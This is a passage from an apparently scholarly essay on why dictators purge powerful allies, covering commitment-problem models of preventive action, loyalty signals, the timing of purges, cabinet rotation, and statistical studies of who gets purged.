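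Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival that is growing stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a version of the model that applies equally well to a ruler and a general, and he lists a coup among the ways one side can use force to secure its share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime yields 100 a year in wealth and privileges. A fight between the ruler and the general would permanently reduce this to 90 a year, all of which would go to the winner. The general would have a 10 percent chance of winning this year, but he is building up a new army that will raise his chance to 40 percent from next year.

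If they fight now, the ruler can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 a year and the general 9. Both would do better with a deal that gave the ruler 85 and the general 15 every year. But next year the general will be able to expect 0.4 × 90 = 36 by fighting, so he will no longer settle for 15, and the ruler will be left with at most 64. Even if the general offered him the whole 100 this year to make up for it, the ruler would get at most 100 + 64 + 64 = 228 over three years by waiting, against 243 by fighting now, so he will attack if he looks at least three years ahead.

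In Powell's model, if both sides care enough about the future, the ruler attacks when

rise in the general's chance of winning × what a fight would leave > what a fight would destroy

Here that is 0.3 × 90 = 27, which is well above 10. A rise of about 11 percentage points would have been enough.

The general in this example has not lied or plotted, and the ruler is not mistaken about him. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. A record of loyalty cannot help the general, because the ruler already knows his motives. The general needs some way to stop himself from using his new army to get a larger share, and he has none.

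In business, a good record is reassuring partly because anyone who cheats loses future trade. Fearon explains why this deterrent fails when cheating eliminates the victim. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbors, neither can rely on punishing the other for cheating, because the victim would be dead. Similarly, a ruler overthrown in a coup cannot punish the general responsible by refusing to work with him again.

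These models have two limits when applied to purges. They assume that the general would take a larger share if he could. A general who preferred the ruler to have it would keep his word, so the ruler still has to guess what the general wants. The models also require the general's power to grow greatly and quickly. If it has stayed the same for twenty years, acting now would not save the ruler from a weaker position later. Powell offers a separate argument for such cases. Guarding against a threat costs something every year, and a ruler who has to pay for spies, rival regiments and favours for as long as the general is in office may find it cheaper to remove him once.

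Fearon doubts that the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause the war in 1914. He thinks German leaders' fear of growing Russian military power made them much more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

### How well a ruler can judge capacity

Mearsheimer says capabilities are reasonably easy to measure because they are largely things people can see and count. Some of what makes an ally dangerous can be measured this way. A ruler knows who commands the garrison in the capital, how many soldiers it has and which officers the commander appointed.

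A general's popularity is much harder to measure than the size of his force, because officers' expectations of each other are as hidden from the ruler as the general's intentions. Officers who would follow him have good reason not to tell the ruler. Fearon similarly notes that states have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. The ruler may know that the general has six regiments but have little idea whether they would obey an order to march on the palace.

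A general's capacity to challenge a ruler can change quickly. A victory can make him famous within weeks, and a ruler's illness can make everyone around the ruler stronger. Fearon and Powell's argument requires a large, rapid shift in power, so it would be much weaker if the general's capacity changed slowly. Mearsheimer and Fearon both give reasons to act against someone who has not yet done anything wrong. Mearsheimer's argument depends on intentions being hidden, while Fearon's preventive war can occur even when they are fully known, provided that power is shifting.

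A ruler can usually tell at a glance that a general could take the capital and a clerk could not, but he has no comparably easy way to tell whether the general is loyal.

### What an ally can do to prove loyalty

An honest ally can try to do something that a disloyal one would not. Yoder explains that a signal is credible if someone who was only pretending would lose by sending it, whether or not an honest person would lose anything. Hostages, shared crimes, family ties and giving up command are the obvious candidates, though some of these change what an ally wants to do rather than reveal it.

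Suppose a general would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 5 from a failed one. With a 40 percent chance of success, his expected gain is 4 and his expected loss is 3, so an attempt is worthwhile. Now suppose he leaves a son at the palace, whom the ruler will kill if the coup fails. If this adds 8 to the general's loss from failure, his expected loss rises to 7.8 and he will stay loyal. The hostage is one of Hobbes's bonds, which hold because someone fears the consequences of breaking them, and it works whether or not the general likes the ruler. But if his chance of success rises to 80 percent, his expected gain is 8 and his expected loss only 2.6, so the same hostage no longer restrains him. A stronger ally therefore has to put more at risk before the ruler can feel safe.

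A shared crime binds an ally to the regime more than to the ruler. An ally who helped the ruler murder his opponents has good reason to fear a popular uprising, which is why Xenophon's Hiero trusted unjust men. The same ally has less reason to fear a coup that he leads himself, since he can then blame the dead ruler for the murders.

Family ties can also make someone both more loyal to a ruler and more of a threat. A relative may feel affection for the ruler, and may lose his own position if the ruler's enemies take over. But if power passes within the family, he is also a possible successor, as Muhammad bin Nayef was in Saudi Arabia.

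Giving up command is the most convincing of these signals, because the ruler doesn't have to guess what the general is thinking. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. If the general with the new army disbanded it, he and the ruler would avoid a fight. He would still be somewhat dangerous, because he would keep his reputation and his friends, but a revolt would be much less likely to succeed.

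A general who gives up his troops to prove his loyalty is at the ruler's mercy, and the ruler's promise to leave him alone is no easier to enforce than the general's promise to stay loyal. Fearon describes a similar problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Yoder thinks this problem is typical, because the most prominent ways for a state to show good intentions also make it more vulnerable, so even states with good intentions hesitate to use them. A general may hesitate for the same reason, so the ruler cannot conclude that one who keeps his troops is disloyal.

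Giving up power gradually may help. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but they may fight if a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes it sharply. By analogy, a general could hand over one provincial regiment at a time and see how the ruler behaved after each, though he could do this less easily with command of the palace guard.

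### Whether intentions can be read

Critics of Mearsheimer accept that certainty is impossible but deny that states have to assume the worst. In a published interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer said that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". His interviewers suggested that Mikhail Gorbachev had communicated his. Gorbachev cut the Soviet forces best suited to a surprise attack, and Western leaders, who at first suspected a trick, found it harder and harder to believe that he was hostile. Mearsheimer replied that the West was reacting to the Soviet Union's loss of power as it collapsed. The case cannot settle the dispute, because Soviet power and behaviour were changing at the same time.

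Specialists still disagree about whether great powers can discern each other's intentions. In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to an article in which Sebastian Rosato had called those intentions inscrutable. Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, covers several periods that others regard as times of mutual trust, including the end of the Cold War, and he concludes that the states involved were acutely uncertain about each other even then.

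Kydd's model contains the critics' most precise argument. Only a hostile player gains from exploiting his partner, so he always gives up more by cooperating than a benign player does. Kydd concludes that however little the two trust each other at first, the first-round stakes can be set so that a benign player will cooperate and a hostile player will not, which means that cooperation proves a player is benign. With the payoffs above, if each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, this happens when the first round is worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second.

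The range shrinks quickly as trust falls. When trust is at 5 percent, the range runs only from 10 to 11 percent, so the players would have to choose the stakes almost exactly. When trust is high, as it is between the ruler and his faithful general, a hostile player will cooperate in any first round worth less than the second. Kydd's solution therefore works best for people who distrust each other and have time to build up from small matters, and it helps much less with finding the one traitor among twenty trusted commanders.

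Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. As he predicted, benign players recognized each other best when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high, but the effect was much smaller than in his model. Even after the most credible signals, players remained quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Players who started with less trust also found it harder to build, although in Kydd's model the right stakes should overcome any amount of distrust. The players risked only small stakes, so a dictator who fears for his life may well be more cautious than they were.

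Hostile behaviour is far more informative than ordinary good conduct, because loyal and disloyal people both have reason to behave well, but a loyal general is unlikely to write to plotters. In Powell's account, British leaders were very unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went when he annexed Austria in 1938. They became increasingly confident that they could not satisfy him after he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, because a state with limited aims would have been unlikely to do that.

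### When capacity decides

Since willingness and the chance of success are multiplied together, halving either one halves the risk. Capacity usually matters more, though, because it varies more from person to person. A ruler with poor information might put the chance of disloyalty at 2 percent for his most trusted ally and 20 percent for his least trusted, a tenfold difference. His allies' chances of success might range from one in ten thousand to one in two, a 5,000-fold difference. If he ranks them by risk, the order will mostly follow capacity.

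Among people equally able to challenge him, a ruler will remove the most willing first. If three generals could each take the capital, and the ruler's police have found letters from one of them to plotters, he has good reason to remove that general and keep the other two. Good evidence of intentions can also protect a powerful ally, as in the middle row of the table. A ruler or an AI that could read intentions reliably would have little need to judge anyone by capacity.

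Capacity therefore outweighs a record of loyalty only where evidence about intentions is weak and misplaced trust would do far more damage than removal. Many dictators probably meet the first condition, because everyone around them has a reason to feign loyalty. The second condition varies more. Mearsheimer thinks that a state can never be sure of another's intentions, yet he opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He told his interviewers that he would have preferred Iraq to have no nuclear weapons, but would rather have contained a nuclear-armed Iraq than fought a preventive war, because he expected the war to be a disaster for the United States.

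## When a ruler acts: timing, counter-coups and milder measures

The removal rule in the previous section treated everyone as equally hard to remove. In practice, a general is much harder to remove than a clerk, because he can fight back with the same regiments that make him a threat. A ruler who purges by capacity therefore most wants to remove the people who are most dangerous to attack. He can attack now, wait for a better moment, or try something milder, such as moving the general to another post.

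### How a purge can cause a coup

A general who is content to serve might value his post at 10 and a successful coup at 20, and he would lose 20 if his coup failed or the ruler killed him. With a 40 percent chance of success, a coup is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 20 = −4 to him, far less than his post. But if he thinks there is a probability *q* that the ruler is about to kill him, staying loyal is worth only 10 − 30*q*. Once *q* passes about 47 percent, the coup has the higher expected value, even if he likes the ruler as much as before.

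The table gives this threshold for generals of different strength. In the last column, the ruler lets the people he removes retire unharmed, an outcome the general values at zero.

| Chance that the general's coup would succeed | How likely death must seem before he strikes | How likely forced retirement must seem before he strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | He never strikes |
| 40% | 47% | He never strikes |
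| 70% | 7% | 20% |

The strongest general fights back on a faint suspicion that the ruler will kill him, while the weakest waits until he is almost certain. A ruler can go further before anyone fights back if people trust him to spare those he dismisses.

A counter-coup is a coup that elites launch because the ruler is purging them or because they expect him to. Sudduth gives Uganda as an example. President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin. This alarmed Amin but left him with his command and the support of most of the army. In January 1971, Amin overthrew Obote while Obote was at a Commonwealth summit in Singapore.

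In Pakistan, Prime Minister Sharif fell out with Musharraf, his army chief, over the 1999 fighting with India at Kargil in Kashmir. Sharif's allies claimed that the generals had duped him, according to The Irish Times' *Seeds of showdown lie in Kashmir conflict*, but Musharraf told the BBC that "everybody was on board". Sharif then seemed to make peace. He promoted Musharraf to chairman of the joint chiefs of staff committee but dismissed him on October 12, according to a Belfer Center account. Musharraf was in Sri Lanka, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Coup rumblings in Islamabad* reported that day, which should have made it harder for him to respond. But Musharraf's officers refused to obey Ziauddin Butt, the successor Sharif had named, and arrested both men.

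The timing suggests that the threat of removal set off the attack, at least in Pakistan. But neither case proves that the general would otherwise have stayed loyal, and Obote and Sharif may have had good reason to fear their generals. Other cases look similar. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, and Mané promptly rebelled. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, describe how President Bazoum of Niger decided at a cabinet meeting in July 2023 to dismiss the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani. Tchiani overthrew him two days later.

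These cases are memorable because the purge failed. In Sudduth's data on officers, the odds of a successful coup were about 50 percent higher for rulers who purged, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

A ruler's suspicion can also increase the threat he fears. A note by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) on a book by the political scientist Philip Roessler describes members of ruling coalitions building personal networks inside the security services, because none of them can credibly promise not to seize power. A general may build such a network only to protect himself, but to the ruler it looks just like preparation for a coup. If the ruler reacts by threatening him, the general needs the network even more.

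### Sudduth's model of timing

Svolik and others have argued that dictators avoid counter-coups by weakening potential challengers without their noticing, but Sudduth points out that purges are often deliberately public. Saddam Hussein usually announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting. Sudduth argues that rulers can purge openly if they choose the right moment.

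Her model has two players, the ruler and the elites with access to armed force, whom she treats as a single group. Both know all of the following numbers:

- *p*₁ is the chance that a coup would succeed now.
- *p*₂ is the chance that a coup would succeed later if the ruler did nothing.
- *π* is what the winner of a fight gets. The whole regime is worth 1, and *π* is less than 1 because fighting destroys some of its value.
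- *c* is how severely the ruler purges. It can be zero or any positive number.
- *k* is what it costs the ruler to purge at all.

The game runs as follows:

1. The ruler chooses *c*, and pays *k* if *c* is above zero.
2. The elites see his choice. They can launch a coup, which succeeds with probability *p*₁ and ends the game, or they can wait. The winner of a coup gets *π* and the loser gets nothing.
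3. If the elites wait, the purge takes effect and lowers their chance of success from *p*₂ to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The ruler offers them a share of the regime, and they either accept it or launch a coup with this reduced chance.

The solution starts from the last step. A late coup would bring the elites *πp*₂/(1 + *c*) on average, so they accept that much and the ruler offers no more. In the second step they compare this share with the *πp*₁ they could expect from a coup now. They wait as long as

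*c* ≤ *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1

The ruler does best by purging exactly up to this limit, which leaves the elites with *πp*₁ instead of *πp*₂. He therefore purges if

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ and *k* ≤ *π*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Suppose a coup has a 20 percent chance of success this year, but the officers will be better organized next year, raising their chance to 50 percent. A fight would leave 0.8 of the regime's value, so a coup now is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them. If the ruler left them alone, they could demand 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 next year. The largest purge they will tolerate is *c* = 0.5/0.2 − 1 = 1.5. It divides next year's chance by 1 + *c* = 2.5, reducing it from 50 to 20 percent and their share from 0.40 to 0.16. They resent the purge, but a coup now would bring them no more than that. The ruler's share rises from 0.60 to 0.84, so the purge is worthwhile if he loses no more than 0.24 by carrying it out.

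If he were greedier and chose *c* = 2, the officers could expect only about 0.13 next year and would strike at once. The ruler would probably win, but after allowing for the risk and the damage, he could expect only 0.64.

The purge in this example only stops the officers from recovering. It leaves them no weaker next year than they are now, which is why they put up with it. The ruler cannot wait until next year because by then the officers would have recovered enough to resist.

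Suppose instead that the chances are reversed, so the officers could win half the time this year but only 20 percent of the time next year. A coup now is worth 0.40 to them, and waiting is worth 0.16 even if the ruler does not purge them, so they attempt a coup immediately. The ruler would like to promise them 0.40 next year, but they know that by then he would need to give them only 0.16. The same commitment problem led the ruler to attack the general with the growing army, but here the officers are the ones about to lose strength. The ruler does not purge, because he would lose *k* and still face the coup.

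In Sudduth's model, the ruler has nothing to offer in the first period. With these numbers, an immediate payment of 0.24 would prevent the coup and leave him with 0.60, compared with the 0.40 he could expect from a fight. Sudduth accepts that such payments would usefully extend the model, but notes that, according to earlier work by Powell, they fail when power shifts far and fast enough. They also would not give the ruler a reason to purge strong officers.

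The model depends on the purge taking effect slowly. That fits Pakistan, where Butt had no time to take control of the army. A ruler who killed many officers at once might weaken the rest immediately, but Sudduth thinks such massacres are rare and possible only for a ruler who already firmly controls the secret police.

The ruler in her model also knows exactly how much the elites will tolerate, so he never provokes a counter-coup by purging too much. Some real rulers do provoke one, presumably because they misjudge *p*₁, which depends on what officers expect of each other. A ruler who is unsure of *p*₁ has reason to stop well short of the limit.

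Treating the elites as one group also hides how differently a purge affects them. The officer who loses his command may lose everything, while his colleagues lose little and may even be promoted. He might want to fight when they do not, and would then have to persuade them to join him.

### Whether rulers purge when their allies are weak

Sudduth argues that elites are temporarily weak just after a successful coup. Everyone has just seen that the new ruler had enough armed supporters to bring down the old one, so few will risk joining another plot. Over time, people become less sure that the ruler still has that support. In Sudan, a few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969, he dismissed three officers from the group that had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, organized a coup, but it failed when other officers refused to join. Nimeiry's side executed el Atta and the other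 leaders.

She collected news reports on all 438 rulers of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. These rulers purged officers or the civilians in charge of the security services in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or about one in ten.

In their first year, rulers who had come to power by coup had between a fifth and a third of other rulers' odds of losing power to one, depending on what else Sudduth took into account. The difference was statistically clear only in roughly the first three years. Her estimates also imply that their odds of purging were about three times those of other rulers in the first year and about one and a half times in the fifth. Some of this could be a new government routinely removing people tied to the old one. But when she left out those purges, the odds in the first year were still about 2.4 times those of other rulers, so the new rulers were also purging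 their own supporters.

Sudduth then estimated each ruler's risk of a coup year by year and compared it with the country's usual level. For each percentage point that the risk fell below that level, the odds of a purge rose by about 8 to 11 percent. Rulers were also more likely to purge the highest ranks when the risk was low.

The second result is weaker than it looks because she could not observe the risk of a coup directly. She predicted it from facts such as how long the ruler had been in office, how he came to power and how much he spent on the military, and those facts may also affect purges in ways unrelated to the risk of a coup. The first result has another possible explanation, which is that officers leave a new ruler alone because he has rewarded them rather than because they are weak.

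Failed coups are just as hard to interpret. Rulers who had survived one had about twice the odds of purging. Sudduth argues that a failed coup discourages further attempts, which would again make it a good time to purge. But after a failed coup, the ruler also has actual plotters to punish.

Roessler's *The Enemy Within* (2011) gives almost the opposite explanation for the purging of old allies. He studied sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers in many regimes shared control of the armed forces with allies from other ethnic groups. No faction can be sure that another won't use its troops to seize power. When a ruler sees this threat growing, he pushes his rivals out, often along with their whole ethnic group. Roessler found that rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the groups that had conspired with them to take power than other groups in the government.

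Those former allies often went to war. In the first three years after a ruler purged them, co-conspirators and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime. Part of the increase must reflect a change of method, because people inside a government can attempt a coup instead of starting a rebellion. Rulers seem willing to accept a higher risk of rebellion to reduce the risk of a coup. In an endorsement of Roessler's 2016 book, the political scientist David Laitin summarizes its argument as being that presidents prefer a civil war on a distant periphery to a coup inside the palace.

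Both scholars expect new rulers to turn on the people who helped them. Roessler thinks they do so because these allies are dangerous, and Sudduth because the allies are, for the moment, less dangerous than usual. Her finding that coup-makers are unusually safe at first supports her view of the timing. But fear also plays a large role in her model. The largest loss a ruler will accept to carry out a purge is *π*(*p*₂ − *p*₁), which grows with the future threat. In the example above, if the officers' chance next year were 70 percent instead of 50, he would accept a loss of up to 0.40 instead of 0.24. A ruler may therefore purge because he expects his allies to become dangerous, and act now because they are not yet strong enough to stop him.

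The pattern may also be limited to people with guns. Baturo and Olar found that dictators who had come to power by coup did not dismiss cabinet ministers at a significantly different rate from other dictators.

### Moving people and dividing their power

A ruler who can separate an ally from his troops and followers may not need to get rid of him. Baturo and Olar argue that regularly moving officials between posts does this. An official who moves every year or two has no time to fill a ministry with his own people, and he still has a good job that he would lose if the regime fell.

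Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire began with bloody purges and then turned to rotating officials. He appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967 and replaced five of them by August. Over the years he reshuffled his cabinet some 60 times, and ministers who lost their posts knew they could return if they stayed loyal. One drawback, according to the economist Gordon Tullock, whom Baturo and Olar quote, is that a dictator may move officials out of jobs that suit them and into jobs that don't, "simply because it is safer for him".

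Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus has used distant postings. Between 1994 and 2020 he had eight heads of the KGB, the security police. He made two of them ambassadors and two the heads of large state companies, moved three to other senior security posts, and let one retire. An ambassador is poorly placed to lead troops into the capital, and even when such a posting amounts to a purge, he still has a salary and a reason not to fight.

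Baturo and Olar measured how common these methods were in the cabinets of 402 dictators in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In an average year, a dictator dismissed 22 percent of his cabinet and reshuffled 18 percent. Dictators who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18 percent and reshuffled 20 percent. The others reshuffled about the same share but dismissed 32 percent.

Dictators who dismissed more ministers were more likely to lose power, even after Baturo and Olar allowed for protests, economic growth, failed coups and regime type. A dictator's estimated chance of losing office in the following year rose from 6.5 percent at the lowest rate of dismissal to about 23.5 percent at the highest. With reshuffling, it fell from 12 percent at the lowest rate to 4 percent at the highest. Dictators who dismissed more ministers also faced more coup attempts and had poorer economies. Baturo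 and Olar think that ministers who fear for their jobs avoid decisions that might turn out badly.

After a failed coup, dismissals were no longer associated with a higher risk, which suggests that a ruler with known enemies may gain from removing them.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether dismissals cause rulers to fall. A ruler may sack more people because he is already in trouble, and Baturo and Olar acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect. They also use rough categories, counting anyone who leaves the cabinet for good as dismissed, including some who retired or died, and anyone who comes back as reshuffled. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, Mobutu's foreign minister, counts as reshuffled because he got his job back in 1979, although a court had sentenced him to death in 1977. Counting such people as dismissed does not change the main results.

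The evidence for how rotation works is also incomplete. If it protected rulers by making plots harder to organize, rulers who reshuffle more should face fewer coup attempts, but Baturo and Olar found no significant effect. Most ministers also have no troops, so a ruler who would be wise to keep his planning minister might still be safer without a particular general.

A ruler can also divide a command. Suppose a general who controls the capital's whole garrison would have a 50 percent chance of seizing power. The ruler splits the garrison between two generals, who would each have a 10 percent chance alone but still a 50 percent chance together. A plotter who wants the better odds now has to approach his colleague. If the colleague is as likely to report him as to join him, the plot succeeds only 25 percent of the time, and many generals would not dare to ask. The ruler can also use one force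 to resist the other. But the army's commanders will distrust each other, which may be a serious handicap in a war.

These measures are milder than prison or death, but they can still provoke a coup. In Sudduth's model, *c* can stand for anything that lowers the elites' future chance of success, including splitting their regiments. A strong general who sees the ruler creating a rival force may decide to act before it is ready. The calculation about timing therefore applies to a new palace guard or a transfer to the provinces as well as to a purge.

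### Buying allies off

In Sudduth's model, the ruler pays the elites whether or not he purges them, and a purge only reduces the payment from 0.40 to 0.16. If purging cost him more than 0.24, he would do better to pay the full 0.40.

Military spending seems to make rulers somewhat safer. In her data, a doubling of the military budget was associated with about 7 to 9 percent lower odds of a successful coup, but also with about 15 percent higher odds of a purge. Some rulers may have used the added safety to purge, though a larger army also has more officers to remove.

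How much a ruler must pay his allies depends on how secure they feel. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends a well-known model of how leaders keep their supporters. Its main finding is that rulers must offer more when insiders are as unsure of their places under the present ruler as they would be after a coup. Suppose a challenger offers each insider 10 a year but can give places to only half of them. An insider who is sure of his current place will stay with the ruler for anything above 5. If he has only an even chance of keeping that place, he needs more than 10. A purge that frightens the survivors can therefore make them more expensive to keep, although it leaves fewer people to pay.

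Rulers can also share power by giving an ally a province or a ministry of his own. This makes the ruler's promises easier to believe, because the ally can defend what he has received. But the ally can also use that power to attack the ruler. Jack Paine calls this the "threat-enhancing effect" in an abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026). In his model, a ruler may prefer facing a revolt to sharing power peacefully, because the ally cannot credibly promise not to use his new strength to demand more.

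Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that rival groups share power only when both are strong. A ruler has less to gain from excluding a group that could fight a serious war from outside the government. A very strong ally may therefore be safer than a moderately strong one, because removing him would be too dangerous. This is a significant exception to the rule that rulers purge people who are able to challenge them. It lasts only while the ally remains strong, so the ruler has good reason to watch for signs that he is weakening.

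### How able a deputy a ruler can afford

A ruler can also avoid the problem by not appointing dangerous people. He has one reason to prefer a less competent deputy in Egorov and Sonin's model, and another in the model by Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Scott Gehlbach, where the deputy can seize power himself.

Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, model a ruler who can look for a deputy among people of varying competence or govern alone. No court enforces his promises to the deputy. An employee whose boss cheats him can resign, but they observe that a dictator may treat resignation as a betrayal and punish it with prison or death, so the deputy's only real alternative to serving may be a coup. If the coup succeeds, the deputy becomes the ruler and has to find a deputy of his own.

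A competent deputy brings in more wealth for the ruler, but he is also more likely to win a coup. The version presented at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2026 adds that he has more to gain from one, because he would be better at preventing coups against himself and so could expect to hold power longer.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these forces interact. Being the ruler is worth 100. A deputy of modest ability would add 20 to the ruler's income, a good one 32 and a brilliant one 45. To keep a deputy loyal, the ruler must pay him 100 times his chance of winning a coup. That chance depends on both the ruler and the deputy, and the table shows what the ruler has left after paying him.

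| Ruler | Chances of a modest, good and brilliant deputy | Ruler's gain from each | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inept | 30%, 50%, 70% | −10, −18, −25 | Rule alone |
| Average | 15%, 25%, 40% | 5, 7, 5 | Good deputy |
| Very able | 5%, 10%, 15% | 15, 22, 30 | Brilliant deputy |

The value of power also matters. If being the ruler were worth 200, perhaps because the country had discovered oil, each deputy would demand twice as much while adding no more than before. The average ruler would then lose by hiring any of them, and so would rule alone.

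In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach names the three outcomes after historical regimes. Idi Amin, who had overthrown the man he served, had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule and often acted as his own defence minister. Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent but no match for Trotsky as a strategist or speaker. For most of his fifteen years in power, Kemal Atatürk worked with İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach thinks partnerships like Atatürk and İnönü's are rare because they need an able ruler who is also lucky enough to find the right deputy at the right time.

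If the model is correct, a ruler may surround himself with mediocrities because he has judged correctly that he would lose to anyone better, not because he is vain or foolish. The model also implies that the same general could be safe under one ruler and in danger under the next, even if his abilities and loyalty stayed the same. The three regimes illustrate the theory but do not test it. A test would need a measure of rulers' competence that did not depend on how long they survived, because otherwise any ruler who kept a brilliant deputy and died in office would count as competent.

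## Whom purges hit: the statistical studies

To learn how a dictator chose whom to purge, researchers need a list of everyone in the ruling group, with some sign of how strong each person was before the dictator made his choice. The list must include the people he kept, because finding that nine in ten of the officials he removed held powerful posts would mean little if nine in ten of those he kept did too. Dictatorships are secretive, so researchers have had to rely on facts they can look up, such as when a person joined the regime, whether he had been a soldier and which ministry he ran.

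### Founders and later arrivals

Goldring and Matthews (2021) listed 572 members of the top decision-making bodies of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. The bodies range from the Soviet Politburo, with 160 members over its lifetime, to a four-man junta in Ecuador. The study counted a member as purged only if he was out of that body and held no other leading post in the state, party or army. By this standard, dictators purged 91 of the 572, or 16 percent.

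They measure capacity by whether someone belonged to the first generation. Dictators purged 46 of the 145 first-generation elites (31.7 percent) and 45 of the 427 later arrivals (10.5 percent).

The gap could have other causes. Founders might be younger, for example, or more often soldiers. Goldring and Matthews therefore estimated the effect of being a founder while holding such differences constant. In all ten versions of the calculation, founders were clearly more likely to be purged, with odds between two and five times those of later arrivals. Being a founder added about 10 percentage points to the chance of being purged in the most cautious version and about 20 in the least cautious.

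Some dictators also purge far more than others, so a few violent ones surrounded by founders could produce the whole pattern. In the appendix, Goldring and Matthews compared only people who had served under the same dictator. The gap shrank, but founders' odds of being purged were still a little over twice those of later arrivals. They also controlled for whether each person had joined a coup attempt against the dictator. Those who had were almost certain to be purged, but the gap between founders and later arrivals hardly changed. Dictators were therefore not just punishing founders who had openly rebelled, though they may have been acting on plots that never reached an attempt.

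The result is less secure in another of their checks. This check used a survival model, which accounts for how soon a purge comes. That matters because someone who joined the Soviet Politburo in 1990 could be purged only within the next year or so. In this model, dictators purged founders at nearly three times the rate of later arrivals. Once Goldring and Matthews adjusted for age, the ratio dropped to between 1.3 and 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this adjustment is a problem because they measured age when a person left the ruling body. A man purged at 50 might otherwise have stayed until 70, so a purge lowers the age recorded for its victim. The same problem affects their finding that older people were safer.

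Even if the gap is real, founders differ from later arrivals in more than power. They may see themselves as the dictator's equals, or resent that he came out on top. A dictator who removes them could be reacting to their willingness to challenge him as well as to their strength.

Being a founder also cannot explain purges in an old regime, where no founders are left. War on the Rocks reports that China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, in January 2026. Since 2022, Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on the Central Military Commission, including Zhang, and dozens of other senior officers have also been removed. Many of these officers owed their promotions to Xi, so under the first-generation argument they should have been among the safer people around him.

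### What happened to them afterwards

A ruler who fears someone's capacity has to consider what that person can still do after losing his post. Goldring and Matthews found that half of the purged founders (23 of 46) went to prison or house arrest, compared with 18 percent of the purged later arrivals (8 of 45). But dictators executed 20 of the later arrivals and only 2 of the founders.

Goldring and Matthews argue that prison is the safest way to deal with someone who has a following. In Angola, President Neto had his interior minister, Nito Alves, expelled from the ruling party's politburo but left him free during the investigation. Alves launched a coup in 1977, before his hearing. It failed, but his men killed seven leading figures of the regime. But killing a rival can provoke a counter-coup. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea is thought to have had ten of the twelve ministers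 in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, overthrew him in 1979 and had him shot.

Imprisoning rivals fits a ruler who worries about their capacity to challenge him, but exiling them fits less well. Such a ruler should avoid sending a well-connected rival abroad, where he can organize freely, as Trotsky did. Yet nine of the ten people who ended up in exile were founders. Some of them may have fled rather than been expelled, since Goldring and Matthews count both as exiles. Also, with only 91 people divided among four outcomes, one violent dictator could account for much of any pattern, although dropping each regime in turn did not change the main results.

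### Soldiers and civilians

Troops are the most obvious source of capacity, so a dictator who purged by capacity alone should remove soldiers more often than civilians. Goldring and Matthews found no clear sign of this in the 572 cases. With the fullest set of controls, the odds of being purged were about 1.3 times as high for people from the military and security services as for others, but the margin of error runs from about half to about three times, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

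The measure is also crude because it records only the last major post a person held before joining the ruling body. It counts a retired general who ran the ministry of agriculture as military and a party official who later took over the secret police as a civilian.

Evidence from much earlier rulers suggests the opposite. Wong and Chan (2021), in *Determinants of political purges in autocracies*, used biographies of the men who served the founding emperors of seven Chinese dynasties. They asked whether rulers purge to protect themselves or to share the spoils with fewer people. Their competing risks model treats a purge as one of several ways a career can end, since a man who dies peacefully can no longer be purged. They found that military experience strongly predicted a purge.

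That supports the self-protection explanation, because an emperor who only wanted to save money would have had no special reason to pick soldiers, unless they were also the best paid. All of these men had served a dynasty's founder, so the comparison is roughly between first-generation elites, and belonging to the founding generation cannot explain the difference. But an emperor who had just conquered his rivals may have had little further use for his generals, while modern dictators often still need theirs.

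### People who helped to overthrow the last ruler

*Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) covers dictators who took power in a coup that replaced the whole ruling group. Such a dictator depends on officers and security chiefs to deal with protests and foreign enemies. The drawback of purging them is the loss of their help, rather than the danger that they will fight back, which earlier models of purges stress. The dictator gains most by removing people who helped to lead the coup, because they have shown that they are willing to overthrow a ruler.

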